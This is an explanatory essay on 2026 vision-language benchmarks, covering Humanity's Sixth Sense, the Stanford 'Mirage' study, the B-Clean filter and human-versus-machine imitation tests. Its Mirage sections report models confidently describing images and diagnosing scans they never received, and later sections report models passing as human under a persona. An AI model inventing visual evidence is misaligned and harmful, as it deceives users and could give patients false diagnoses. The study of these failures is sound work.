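*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from the AI company Elorian, presents a benchmark of questions about things a scene implies without showing directly, such as whether the people around an aeroplane are visitors or crew. It is much harder to write a program that answers such questions than one that follows a line. Elorian built the benchmark with Scale AI, a firm that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Its 522 tasks, 288 with still images and 234 with video, cover what happened before or will happen next, what fits or is in reach, what people in the scene intend, and what rules or patterns apply. Answers are open-ended rather than chosen from a list, and each must meet every point in a marking guide that people wrote for that question.

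In one item, a striped flag flies from a pole against the sky, and the question is which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is towards the camera, because the flag's loose end points towards the viewer, which makes the flag look short. Wind blowing across the scene would stretch it sideways to its full length. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each had three attempts, and all nine answers were that the wind blew from right to left. The models may have answered based on how flags usually look in photographs, where most stream to one side.

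| October 2026 | All tasks | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.3% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 47.2% | 34.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8% | 44.7% | 36.0% |

GPT-6 Astra did worst on questions about what people think and intend, at 46.1%. People also found these the hardest, but still got 89.1%.

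Three models from Kimi's table can be compared on the exam, on BabyVision and on this test.

| | People | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 88.6% (best experts, estimated) | 89.3% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| BabyVision, models with Python | 94.1% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 93.1% | 34.5% | 30.0% | 25.5% |

In the summer of 2026, the same models roughly matched the best students, came fairly close to adults on children's puzzles, and correctly answered only about a quarter to a third of the questions that people answer almost without thinking. This last gap is closing too. By October, GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points higher on Humanity's Sixth Sense than Claude Fable 5, the strongest model on that benchmark in Kimi's July table. It still trailed people by about 40 points, though the evaluation came before GPT-6.2 Astra. Progress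 has been uneven. GPT-6 Sol scored only about a point more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored slightly less than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Do testers pick what models fail?

The obvious objection to these results is that researchers who want to show a weakness will choose questions that models get wrong. If a model answers 95% of simple questions correctly and a tester keeps only the other 5%, the model scores zero on the resulting test, and anyone who sees only that score will think the model cannot see. AdVQA and ZeroBench both selected questions this way.

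BabyVision does not describe selecting questions by whether models could answer them. Chen and colleagues chose pictures that resembled examples from children's tests, and their experts checked that each answer was clear and came from the image. They did select by topic, deciding which kinds of task to include and leaving out pictures that depend on reading or cultural knowledge, where models are strong. The benchmark therefore tests one part of vision, as Chen and colleagues say.

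The published examples from Humanity's Sixth Sense are more likely to mislead than its scores. Elorian's announcement shows six questions, and three named models failed all six on every attempt. Across the whole benchmark, the same models passed between 42% and 54% of the tasks. Some of the answers are also debatable. One question shows a painted landscape and asks from which side of the frame a traveller with two dogs entered. The marking guide lists the bottom edge as the correct answer, and the models answered the lower left.

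Defenders of such tests reply that people find the questions easy. Adults scored 94% on one and 93% on the other, so the questions cannot be very obscure, and most of the marking must match what people see. This is a good defence of using the tests to check whether a machine understands images as people do, because a machine that did would not fail hundreds of questions that nearly everyone gets right, however researchers found them. But it doesn't justify using them to measure how far behind people the machine is in general, which depends on how common such questions are among all the questions people might ask about a picture.

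The choice of questions also skews the exams. Yue and colleagues drew the MMMU questions from subjects that people spend years studying, and removed about a tenth of those they had collected because they were too easy. This favours a system that has read most of the world's textbooks, just as BabyVision favours people, who have spent years looking at things. Neither set is a fair sample of what people use their eyes for in a day. The exam is more relevant to someone who wants a model to read charts, and the flag and block tests are more relevant to someone who wants it to look after a kitchen.

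## 2026: high scores with the images removed

By the end of 2025 the best models had almost caught up with the best students on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed the questions that text-only models could answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University tested how much such scores depended on the images by giving leading models the questions from six benchmarks without them. The models kept most of their scores.

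Blind baselines go back to the first VQA experiments. Researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. The Stanford team instead left the image out without mentioning it, a procedure they called mirage mode, and the models answered as if they had seen one.

### Descriptions of missing pictures

Asadi and colleagues first measured how often models do this. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from X-rays to paintings, and sent the questions to models with no picture attached. The sensible reply to every question is that there is no picture.

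Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a licence plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and estimated the size of a crowd at 98 people. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle, and both listed the features that supposedly identified it.

GPT-5 then read every reply and judged whether it mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. It averaged more than 60% for every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Benchmark testers often instruct models to rely on the visual evidence, and when the team added such an instruction, most rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

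The instruction implies that there is a picture, which makes it somewhat reasonable for a model to answer as if there were one, though a person would still ask where it was. The models' answers mentioned the missing picture more often in ordinary chat apps than through the API, until the team added the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question. Because that line is false, this version of the test is harsher.

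Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It often answered "normal", but overall it named diseases more often, including heart attacks and skin cancer. If an image fails to upload and nobody notices, a patient could receive an alarming diagnosis that is not based on any image.

The mirage rate shows whether a model reports that it has no picture, but not how it uses a picture when it has one. The team used benchmarks to study that.

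### Benchmark scores without the pictures

The six benchmarks were MMMU-Pro, two sets of questions about videos, and three medical or biological tests: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine). The team tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on each, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

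On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. On individual benchmarks they kept between 60% and 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

For three of the benchmarks and three of the models, the paper also gives the number of questions answered correctly without images, so readers can calculate the shares directly.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept |
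|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |

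These shares are mostly lower than the paper's averages. They also conflict with its statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and gained 37 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points. The figures may come from separate runs.

Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with the images but lowest on all three benchmarks without them, so its lead came from the images. Seeing the images raised the three models' scores by between 17 and 40 points, compared with about seven for the best program of 2015.

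The mirage score also counts lucky guesses. The 430 VQA-RAD questions all have a yes or no answer, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. On MMMU-Pro, which the team ran in its four-option format, random guessing scores 25%. Subtracting that from both of GPT-5.1's scores lowers the share of its score that it kept without the images from 63% to 45%. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, where chance is 20%, the share falls from 47% to 25%.

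The models still beat chance by a wide margin, about 20 to 25 points on MMMU-Pro, although its makers had filtered out questions that the language models of 2024 could guess. Newer models know more, and some of the questions, which have been public since 2024, may have been in their training data. Asadi and colleagues found one sign of this when Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose if the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learnt something about how those tests are put together.

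### Beating radiologists without an X-ray

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the images removed. The model has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while some leading models have hundreds of billions. On the private test questions, it outscored all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

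The model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. It must have learnt from the training questions which answers tend to go with which wordings. The question-only program of 2015 did the same thing when it outscored people who could not see the image.

This result undermines any claim that a model reads X-rays better than a radiologist because it scores higher on ReXVQA. The contest was uneven, since the radiologists had presumably not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The larger models had not had this training either, and they did worse than the small model, so the result does not show that they were ignoring the X-rays.

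### Telling a model to guess

To compare mirage mode with the usual check, the team gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three benchmarks twice, both times without images. In one run, they also told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower with that instruction on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23 subjects, guessing in five, and the two tied in two. If the prompts worked equally well, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

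Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, whereas a model that assumes there is an image also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. That is possible, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from simpler explanations. A model that learns it lacks the evidence may decline to answer, or may second-guess a correct hunch. The team tested only one model this way, and they say their account of the mechanism is an inference.

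Whatever its cause, the result matters for benchmark design. MicroVQA used guessing to find and remove questions with language shortcuts. If mirage mode gets more answers right than guessing does, a filter based on guessing will miss some of those questions.

### B-Clean

The team's remedy, B-Clean, filters existing benchmarks. It runs every model under comparison in mirage mode and deletes each question that at least one of them answers correctly. All the models then answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and also removes any others that model can answer, but the team did not use it here.

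The procedure cut MMMU-Pro from 1,730 questions to 428, MicroVQA from 1,042 to 240, and MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 to 514.

| Accuracy with images | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, full | 76.0% | 68.0% | 81.0% |
| MMMU-Pro, cleaned | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| MicroVQA, full | 61.5% | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| MicroVQA, cleaned | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, full | 65.5% | 65.9% | 77.8% |
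| MedXpertQA-MM, cleaned | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |

Scores held up fairly well on MMMU-Pro but fell on MicroVQA to about what random guessing earns on five-option questions. The paper also reports that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, and after cleaning they were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM.

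### How much luck removes

About three quarters of the questions had to be removed, but none of the three models reached 50% without the images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a paper from October 2026, cites earlier work as finding that "at least one frontier model answered three quarters of the questions correctly". If this refers to B-Clean, it could easily lead readers to conclude that a single model scored 75% without the images.

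B-Clean deletes a question if any model gets it right, even by chance. Suppose three models pick at random among five options. Each is wrong 80% of the time, so all three are wrong on 0.8³, or 51%, of the questions, and B-Clean would delete the other 49%. With ten such models, it would delete 89%.

The real models did better than random on MicroVQA, with 456, 468 and 335 questions right. If their successes had been independent of each other, the share deleted would have been

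1 − (1 − 456/1042) × (1 − 468/1042) × (1 − 335/1042) ≈ 79%

B-Clean deleted 77% of the questions, so the models' correct answers overlapped barely more than those of three independent models with the same hit rates would have. If the models had all answered the same giveaway questions correctly, the share deleted would have been much closer to 45%, the best single model's hit rate.

| | MicroVQA | MMMU-Pro |
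|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,042 | 1,730 |
| Right without images (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro) | 456, 468, 335 | 829, 858, 772 |
| Deleted if three models guessed at random | 49% | 58% |
| Deleted if the models' successes were independent | 79% | 85% |
| Deleted by B-Clean | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Share each model could answer from the text, corrected for luck | 15% to 31% | 26% to 33% |

The models' correct answers overlap more on MMMU-Pro, where B-Clean removed ten points fewer than it would have if those answers were independent. This suggests that a core of questions can be answered from the text alone.

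The last row of the table corrects for chance with the formula MuseBench uses, which assumes that a model either knows the answer from the text or picks at random. The estimate is rough because a model can also rule out one or two options and guess among the rest. Still, a share between 15% and 33% is far below three quarters.

B-Clean also deletes many questions on which the images helped. With images, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 of the MicroVQA questions correctly, including about 56 of the 240 that B-Clean kept. It therefore answered about 661 of the 802 deleted questions correctly with the images but only 335 without them, so it answered at least 326 of them correctly only with the images.

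The remaining questions are also an unrepresentative sample, because all three models got them wrong without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on them. An unusually large share have wording that points to a wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key are also unusually common, because a model that reasons well will miss those questions every time. This may partly explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the cleaned MicroVQA.

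Asadi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that a high deletion rate does not necessarily mean a poor benchmark, that the result depends on which models take part, and that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing those models with each other. B-Clean has an advantage for that purpose, since no model can gain from a question that any of them could answer without the image.

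A less wasteful filter would ask each model several times, as Yuan and colleagues did for the 18 benchmarks behind MMGist. Five models, most of them small, answered each question eight times without the image, and the team deleted a question only if more than half of the 40 answers were right (more than 80% for yes/no questions). Random guessing among four options would almost never get more than half right. The filter removed 40.7% of the 23,250 questions.

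### What other audits found

Tests by Yuan and colleagues confirm that models can answer many of these questions from the text alone. The five models they tested averaged 66.7% without images on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. In 2023, GPT-4 had scored 33.8% on MMMU's test questions without the pictures. The team filtered out questions that models could answer without images, as well as very easy and faulty ones, which left 15.7% of MMMU's questions and 96% of the ZeroBench puzzles.

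Yet the ranking of 27 models barely changed when Yuan and colleagues tested them on the filtered questions instead of the full pool. Scores fell by 20 points on average, but the top three models kept their places and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one place. Questions that can be answered without the image seem to raise all the models' scores by similar amounts. This makes them a bigger problem for claims that a model has matched people than for claims that one model is better than another, since people don't have as much textbook knowledge as the models.

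The filters also found 695 questions that none of twelve models had answered correctly. Human reviewers judged 28% of these to be faulty, for instance because the answer key was wrong. B-Clean has no step that would catch these faulty questions.

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) used people instead of models to find out which benchmark questions need the image. The team took 1,000 questions each from MMMU, ScienceQA and SEED-Bench, keeping only those that most people could answer normally. For each question, five people saw the picture and the answer options without the question, and another five saw the question and the options without the picture. If at least three of the five answered correctly, the team counted what they had seen as enough to answer the question.

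The results fall into four groups.

| What was enough | Example |
|---|---|
| Picture or question | The capital of Wyoming, with a map that highlights the state |
| Question only | The colour of a sidewalk, with gray among the options |
| Picture only | Which property fits "this object", shown as a brightly coloured kite |
| Neither alone | The colour of the chair next to the blue couch |

Only the last group tests whether someone can combine a question with a picture. The proportions varied between the three benchmarks.

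Luck also affects this audit. If a question has four options, at least three of five guessers will be right about 10% of the time. If it has two, like the question about the kite, they will be right half the time. The annotators also agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer from one half of the material. Zhang and colleagues say that such labels depend on what the annotators know. They present their automatic method, which matched the human labels on 61% of questions, as an estimate.

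The sidewalk example shows a limit of all these audits. A model that answers "gray" may have relied on what sidewalks usually look like or on the image itself. Showing that a question can be answered without the image does not establish that a particular model answered it that way.

Other experiments found models that depended heavily on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images and their original questions from 21 benchmarks, and required models to answer in their own words. Six small open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them. Each model lost 34 to 61 percentage points.

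These models kept about 10% to 15% of their accuracy without images, while the Stanford team's kept 70% to 80%. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer format. Without answer options, lucky guesses are rare and models cannot pick up clues from the choices. A model that correctly replies that it sees no image also scores zero. The models also differ, since large commercial models know more and can guess better. Singla and colleagues did not test the commercial models without images because of the cost.

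The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions from the images alone, so that no wording came from an existing benchmark. Every model scored lowest on these questions. Human reviewers had to correct 43% of the answers Gemini supplied.

### Using the picture a little

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks, one of which, POPE, asks whether a given object is in a photograph. With no image, accuracy fell to near chance, but most models stayed well above chance when much of the picture was blacked out or mixed with noise. For two of the models, discarding three quarters of the data that the image encoder passes to the language part lowered their scores by only about three points.

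The team then removed the object itself. When they blacked out its exact shape, the largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B, still answered that the object was there in 90% of cases, compared with 96% for the untouched photographs. The black shape weakens this evidence, because a patch in the shape of a baseball glove is a good clue that there was a glove. A fairer test was to replace the object with something unrelated. The correct answer was then always no, but the models answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time, apparently based on the rest of the scene. A blind baseline would miss this, because the models did need a picture, though not the part that the question was about.

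Lan and colleagues also added "unknown" as a possible answer. With no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and the other chose it 11% of the time. Two of those six did choose it about 80% of the time when the image was mostly noise.

### From blind answers to blindness

Sceptics took the Stanford results as evidence about the models as well as the tests. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, called the Stanford paper damning. He concluded that jobs that depend on visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques.

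The study doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It shows that a high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a model can see, not that the models cannot see. Asadi and colleagues write that they "do not claim that models never use images", and in their own figures images add 36 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro. Marcus could reply that the models were also bad at following lines and counting blocks. That is better evidence for his view, because text helps little with such tasks, but the evidence has been changing quickly.

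Reading a model's explanation is not enough to tell whether it used the picture. In mirage mode, models described features of pictures they had never received, and Asadi and colleagues could not tell these descriptions from ones that models wrote with an image. Testers have to change or remove the image and see whether the answer changes. The team wants benchmarks to do this routinely and report the difference between scores with and without the image. It also wants more test questions kept private or regularly replaced.

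In *Mirage Probes*, a 2026 conference paper, researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models. The classifiers could detect when a model was answering as if it had seen a picture that wasn't there, which a comparison based only on the words of the question could not. The researchers argue that a model sometimes answers from the text without involving its visual processing, and sometimes builds a false picture internally and answers from that. Deleting questions with revealing wording would help in the first case but not the second. The evidence comes from only two models, and detecting a pattern does not prove that it causes the answer.

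### Repeats and repairs

Models were describing images they hadn't been given before the Stanford study. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* that OpenAI's o3 model still answered 86.7% of a set of test questions after OpenAI removed the images. He blames incentives, since users complain about refusals while an invented answer looks like success. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I can't see an image" add to this incentive.

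Two later studies found the same behaviour on larger sets of models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields and found mirage rates between 57% and 75%. Adding a separate program that checks whether the image is relevant to the question, and withholds the answer if it isn't, cut the rate to 7.5%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave ten models either a blank picture or the wrong one, and they answered anyway in 45% to 88% of cases.

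Both studies count answers given without relevant visual evidence, including answers about blank or unrelated pictures, so their rates are not directly comparable with those from Phantom-0. Neither shows how much of a benchmark score remains when the images are removed. Nobody appears to have published that figure for the models that scored 88% or 89% on MMMU-Pro in late 2026, passing the best students' estimated score. The figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are already a year old.

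The researchers who tested the ten models also retrained them on examples where the correct response to a blank or wrong picture was to decline to answer. The rate of unfounded answers fell to between 3% and 18%. The models stopped answering questions about blank images, and most of the remaining errors involved a wrong picture of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's scan. The retrained models also sometimes declined to answer when they had the right picture.

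## 2026: can judges tell machine answers from human ones?

In an imitation test, judges try to tell machine answers from human ones. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran such tests for *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. A preprint from September 2025 contains the details. They collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems. Then 1,916 people and ten programs judged whether answers came from a person or a machine, in 72,191 tests.

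### The six tasks

| Task | What people and AI systems did | What a human judge saw |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | Described a photograph in at least six words | The photograph and one caption |
| Word association | Gave a word that goes with a cue, such as "memorable" | The cue and one reply |
| Conversation | Chatted by text, usually 12 messages each | Part or all of the chat |
| Colour estimation | Chose a photograph's dominant colour from 11 options | The photograph and one colour |
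| Object detection | Named three things in a photograph, one word each | The photograph and the words |
| Attention prediction | People looked at a picture while a device tracked their eyes, and programs predicted where people would look | The picture, with moving circles marking each place the gaze rested |

Most of the AI systems did only one task. The captions came mainly from captioning programs such as BLIP and ClipCap, the colours and objects mainly from commercial image services, and the eye movements from models of human attention. The team later tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on all six tasks.

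Half of the answers each judge saw came from people. Judges had to choose "human" or "machine" for each answer and normally got no feedback. The team checked that judges were paying attention by mixing in absurd answers, such as a caption that repeated one word. Judges labelled more than 75% of these as machine-made.

### What human judges could tell

A judge who called every answer human would be right about all the human answers and wrong about all the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an average, which they called imitation detectability:

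detectability = ½ × (share of human answers labelled human + share of machine answers labelled machine)

Random guessing scores 50% and perfect judgement scores 100%.

| Task | Human answers that people labelled human | Machine answers that people labelled machine | Detectability, human judges | Detectability, trained programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% | 94% |
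| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| Colour estimation | 55% | 61% | 58% | lower than people |
| Object detection | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Attention prediction | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

People did slightly better than chance on every task, but too little better for a single judgement to be worth much. They took 67% of the human captions for human, and also 54% of the machine ones. If both kinds are equally common and a judge says "human", the chance that a person wrote the caption is

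0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.54) ≈ 55%

Judges who know that machines are taking part also suspect people, so a machine can do as well as a person without convincing every judge. Judges at the 2015 COCO challenge took almost the same share of human captions for human as judges in the new study did, but the share for machine captions has changed much more. In 2015, 31.7% of the captions by Google's program passed as human. In the new study, the machine average was 54%, and BLIP, the best imitator among the main captioning programs, reached 63%. The judges and photographs were different, but a rise this large probably reflects better captions.

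The result for eye movements means less. When the team laid one set of eye movements over the wrong picture, judges were right only half the time about whether a person or a machine had produced it. When the circle never left one spot, they noticed 82% of the time. Judges seem to have looked for a lifelike path without checking whether it fitted the picture, so a program could pass this task with eye movements unrelated to the image.

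### Programs as judges

Most of the program judges were simple classifiers. For captions, a language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning, and the classifier learnt from labelled examples which lists tended to come from people. It never received the photographs, yet it did much better than human judges who could see them. No single feature, such as sentence length or punctuation, was enough to identify the machine captions.

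In the conversation task, the classifier processed one sentence at a time. It detected Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, more easily than any other system, although human judges had found it the hardest to detect. People probably follow the meaning of a conversation and miss habits of phrasing that a classifier detects.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* cites the word association results, where the programs recognised 91% of the machine answers and people recognised 47%, and concludes that machines are far better than people at spotting other machines. The gap in that task is partly an artefact, because three of the five original systems had chosen the word nearest to the cue in a space of numbers like the ones described above, and the classifiers measured distances in the same spaces. When a classifier and a system shared a space, detection was almost perfect.

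The comparison was also uneven, because the classifiers learnt from many labelled answers and the human judges usually had none. The team therefore retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as people had received in a separate experiment with feedback (40 for captions). People then did better than the classifiers on captions and colours, about as well on conversation, and still worse on the other three tasks. GPT-4o, judging without any training, was nearly ten points worse than people on captions but better than people on colours, objects and eye movements.

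A detector also has to work on systems it was not trained on. When tested on such systems, classifiers still beat people on captions and word associations, but did slightly worse than people on conversation.

Websites also use programs as judges when they ask visitors to complete a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle, often made of pictures, to show that they are human. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that people often call the CAPTCHA a "reverse Turing Test" because a machine acts as the interrogator.

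### Right answers that give a machine away

For a photograph of a train in the object task, a person wrote "track", "train" and "tree", while Amazon's image service answered "train", "transportation" and "vehicle". All three of the service's words are correct, but they name the same object, which a person listing what they see would be unlikely to do. The answer would get full marks on a test of accuracy, but a judge would have good reason to think it came from a machine.

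Zhang and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a dog so well hidden that both people and a machine take it for a wolf. Suppose eight people out of ten say "wolf" and two say "dog".

| Answer | Marked against the facts | Marked by the VQA dataset's basic rule | In an imitation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Right | Two thirds of a mark | Looks odd, since few people say it |
| Wolf | Wrong | Full marks | Passes easily |

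A judge who also sees a wolf will think "dog" is a mistake, and may think a machine made it. The VQA rule favors the same answers, but less strongly.

Another example from Zhang and colleagues is less convincing. In a beach photograph, a man sits on the sand with his head out of view, next to a child buried up to the neck. GPT-4 described the man, the child and the sea accurately and called the scene playful. A person wrote that the boy's head looked like the man's, as if he had taken it off. Zhang and colleagues treat GPT-4's answer as correct but unlike a human one. But the illusion is the point of the photograph, and GPT-4 left it out, so an examiner who asked why the picture was funny would have marked it down too.

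Machines can also match people's accuracy and still make different mistakes. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, from 2021, reports that the best image classifiers had overtaken people on most of its tests with distorted or unusual pictures. People and classifiers still got different pictures wrong, while most classifiers tended to make the same errors as each other. Suppose two people and a program each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly, but the people mostly miss the same 20 and the program misses a different 20. A judge who knew which pictures people find hard could pick out the program.

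A machine can fail the test because it sees the dog, so passing as human is a doubtful goal for machine vision. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, summarises an article in *Science* that makes a similar argument about AI in general. The article proposes asking whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, and whether working with it helps people and society. Zhang and colleagues study imitation because people increasingly need to know whether they are dealing with a machine, for instance when a message may be a scam. They do not claim that imitation measures intelligence.

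### Good imitators and high scorers

Zhang and colleagues use captioning results to argue that a program's standard scores have little to do with how well it imitates humans. GIT scored better than BLIP on the usual captioning measures, but BLIP passed for human more often. BLIP and another program, OFA, were about equally hard to detect despite different scores.

The likely reason is that BLEU and CIDEr favour safe captions, while a judge asks only whether some person might have written the caption.

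The comparison covers at most nine captioning programs, too few to establish that two measures are unrelated. In the object task, the most accurate system was also the best imitator. This was Detectron2, a Facebook program with high scores on standard detection tests, which fooled judges 49% of the time, compared with 35% for the next best system. The study did not compare imitation with scores on VQA v2, MMMU or any other benchmark of questions about images.

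The result for GPT-4o shows that one general model can be a good imitator in every task. Its detectability ranged from 56% for eye movements down to 44% for naming objects. A figure below 50% means that judges called the machine's answers human more often than they did the people's. The difference is

1 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.12

or 12 percentage points. GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and so are the others in the study. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Human or Machine?*, published the first version in November 2022, and many of the systems date from around then. The newest, such as Claude 3.7, are from 2025. The averages in the table above therefore describe mostly older technology, and they cannot show how quickly machines are becoming harder to detect.

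### When the judge can ask questions

In the six main tasks, judges saw a finished answer and could not ask for another. This is the most serious difference from Turing's game, in which the interrogator chooses the questions. Even in the conversation task, judges just read the chat afterwards, and longer chats made detection only slightly easier.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built an app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time. The judges identified both correctly every time, but there were only ten conversations, averaging 2.5 exchanges, and in three the person was pretending to be a machine. GPT-3.5's safety training also made it prone to admit that it was an AI. The team then replaced it with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with the safeguards switched off. In 188 further trials with 28 participants, the judges were sometimes wrong, though they did better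 the more questions they asked.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a stronger live result from a text-only test. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the model was instructed to play a human character. A larger Llama model with the same instructions won 56% of its games, which is statistically no different from the people it played against. UC San Diego reports that the team repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, so the result does not depend on the original five-minute limit.

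Judges also talked to GPT-4o without a character to play, and chose it as the human only 21% of the time. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, got 23%. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where judges saw finished answers, GPT-4o was nearly indistinguishable from people. A claim that a model "passes the Turing test" therefore means little unless we know the format of the test and the instructions the model received.

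Critics can also object that the judges were amateurs, and there is some evidence that experience helps. The 33 AI experts recruited by Zhang and colleagues were better than other judges at recognising machine answers, though no better at recognising human ones. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, detected machines more accurately. A short course of feedback raised accuracy on eye movements from 57.5% to 62%, but none of the gains across the tasks was statistically significant. Defenders of using amateurs can reply that Turing had an average interrogator in mind, and that scammers mostly write to people who are not experts.

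### Help for the machines and rules for the people

A machine that passes may owe some of its success to the researchers who prepared it. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games until Jones and Bergen told it what kind of person to be. According to UC San Diego, Bergen explained that models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. Zhang and colleagues cut off the newer chatbots' replies when they ran longer than a typical human message. They also generated a new conversation when an older model got stuck repeating itself, and dropped one chatbot whose conversations were too poor. In everyday use, these faults would have revealed that the chatbots were machines.

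Some of this help is defensible. Turing let the machine use any strategy, and matching message length makes judges focus on the content. Discarding failed conversations is harder to justify, because a real interrogator would have seen them.

The human captions in the captioning test had a similar problem. The people writing them followed rules much like those behind COCO's captions, from which most of the programs had learnt, so they wrote in the machines' usual style. The rules also excluded many of the clues a judge might have used, such as jokes or guesses about the story behind the picture, what might happen next or what anyone in it might say. For one photograph, the person wrote "a woman with an umbrella walking on a pier" and OFA wrote "a person walking on a dock with an umbrella", which gives a judge almost no way to tell which caption is human.

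None of the judges could question a person and a machine about the same picture, which would be the closest visual equivalent of Turing's game. A judge who could do that in late 2026 would have two good ways to catch a leading model. One would be to ask expert questions about a chemical structure, a medical scan and a page of sheet music, since hardly anyone could answer all three. The other would be to show the photograph of the flag from Humanity's Sixth Sense and ask which way the wind is blowing, which leading models got wrong every time. Telling the model to play an ordinary person would protect it only from the expert questions, since pretending not to know things would not help it see which way the flag is pointing.
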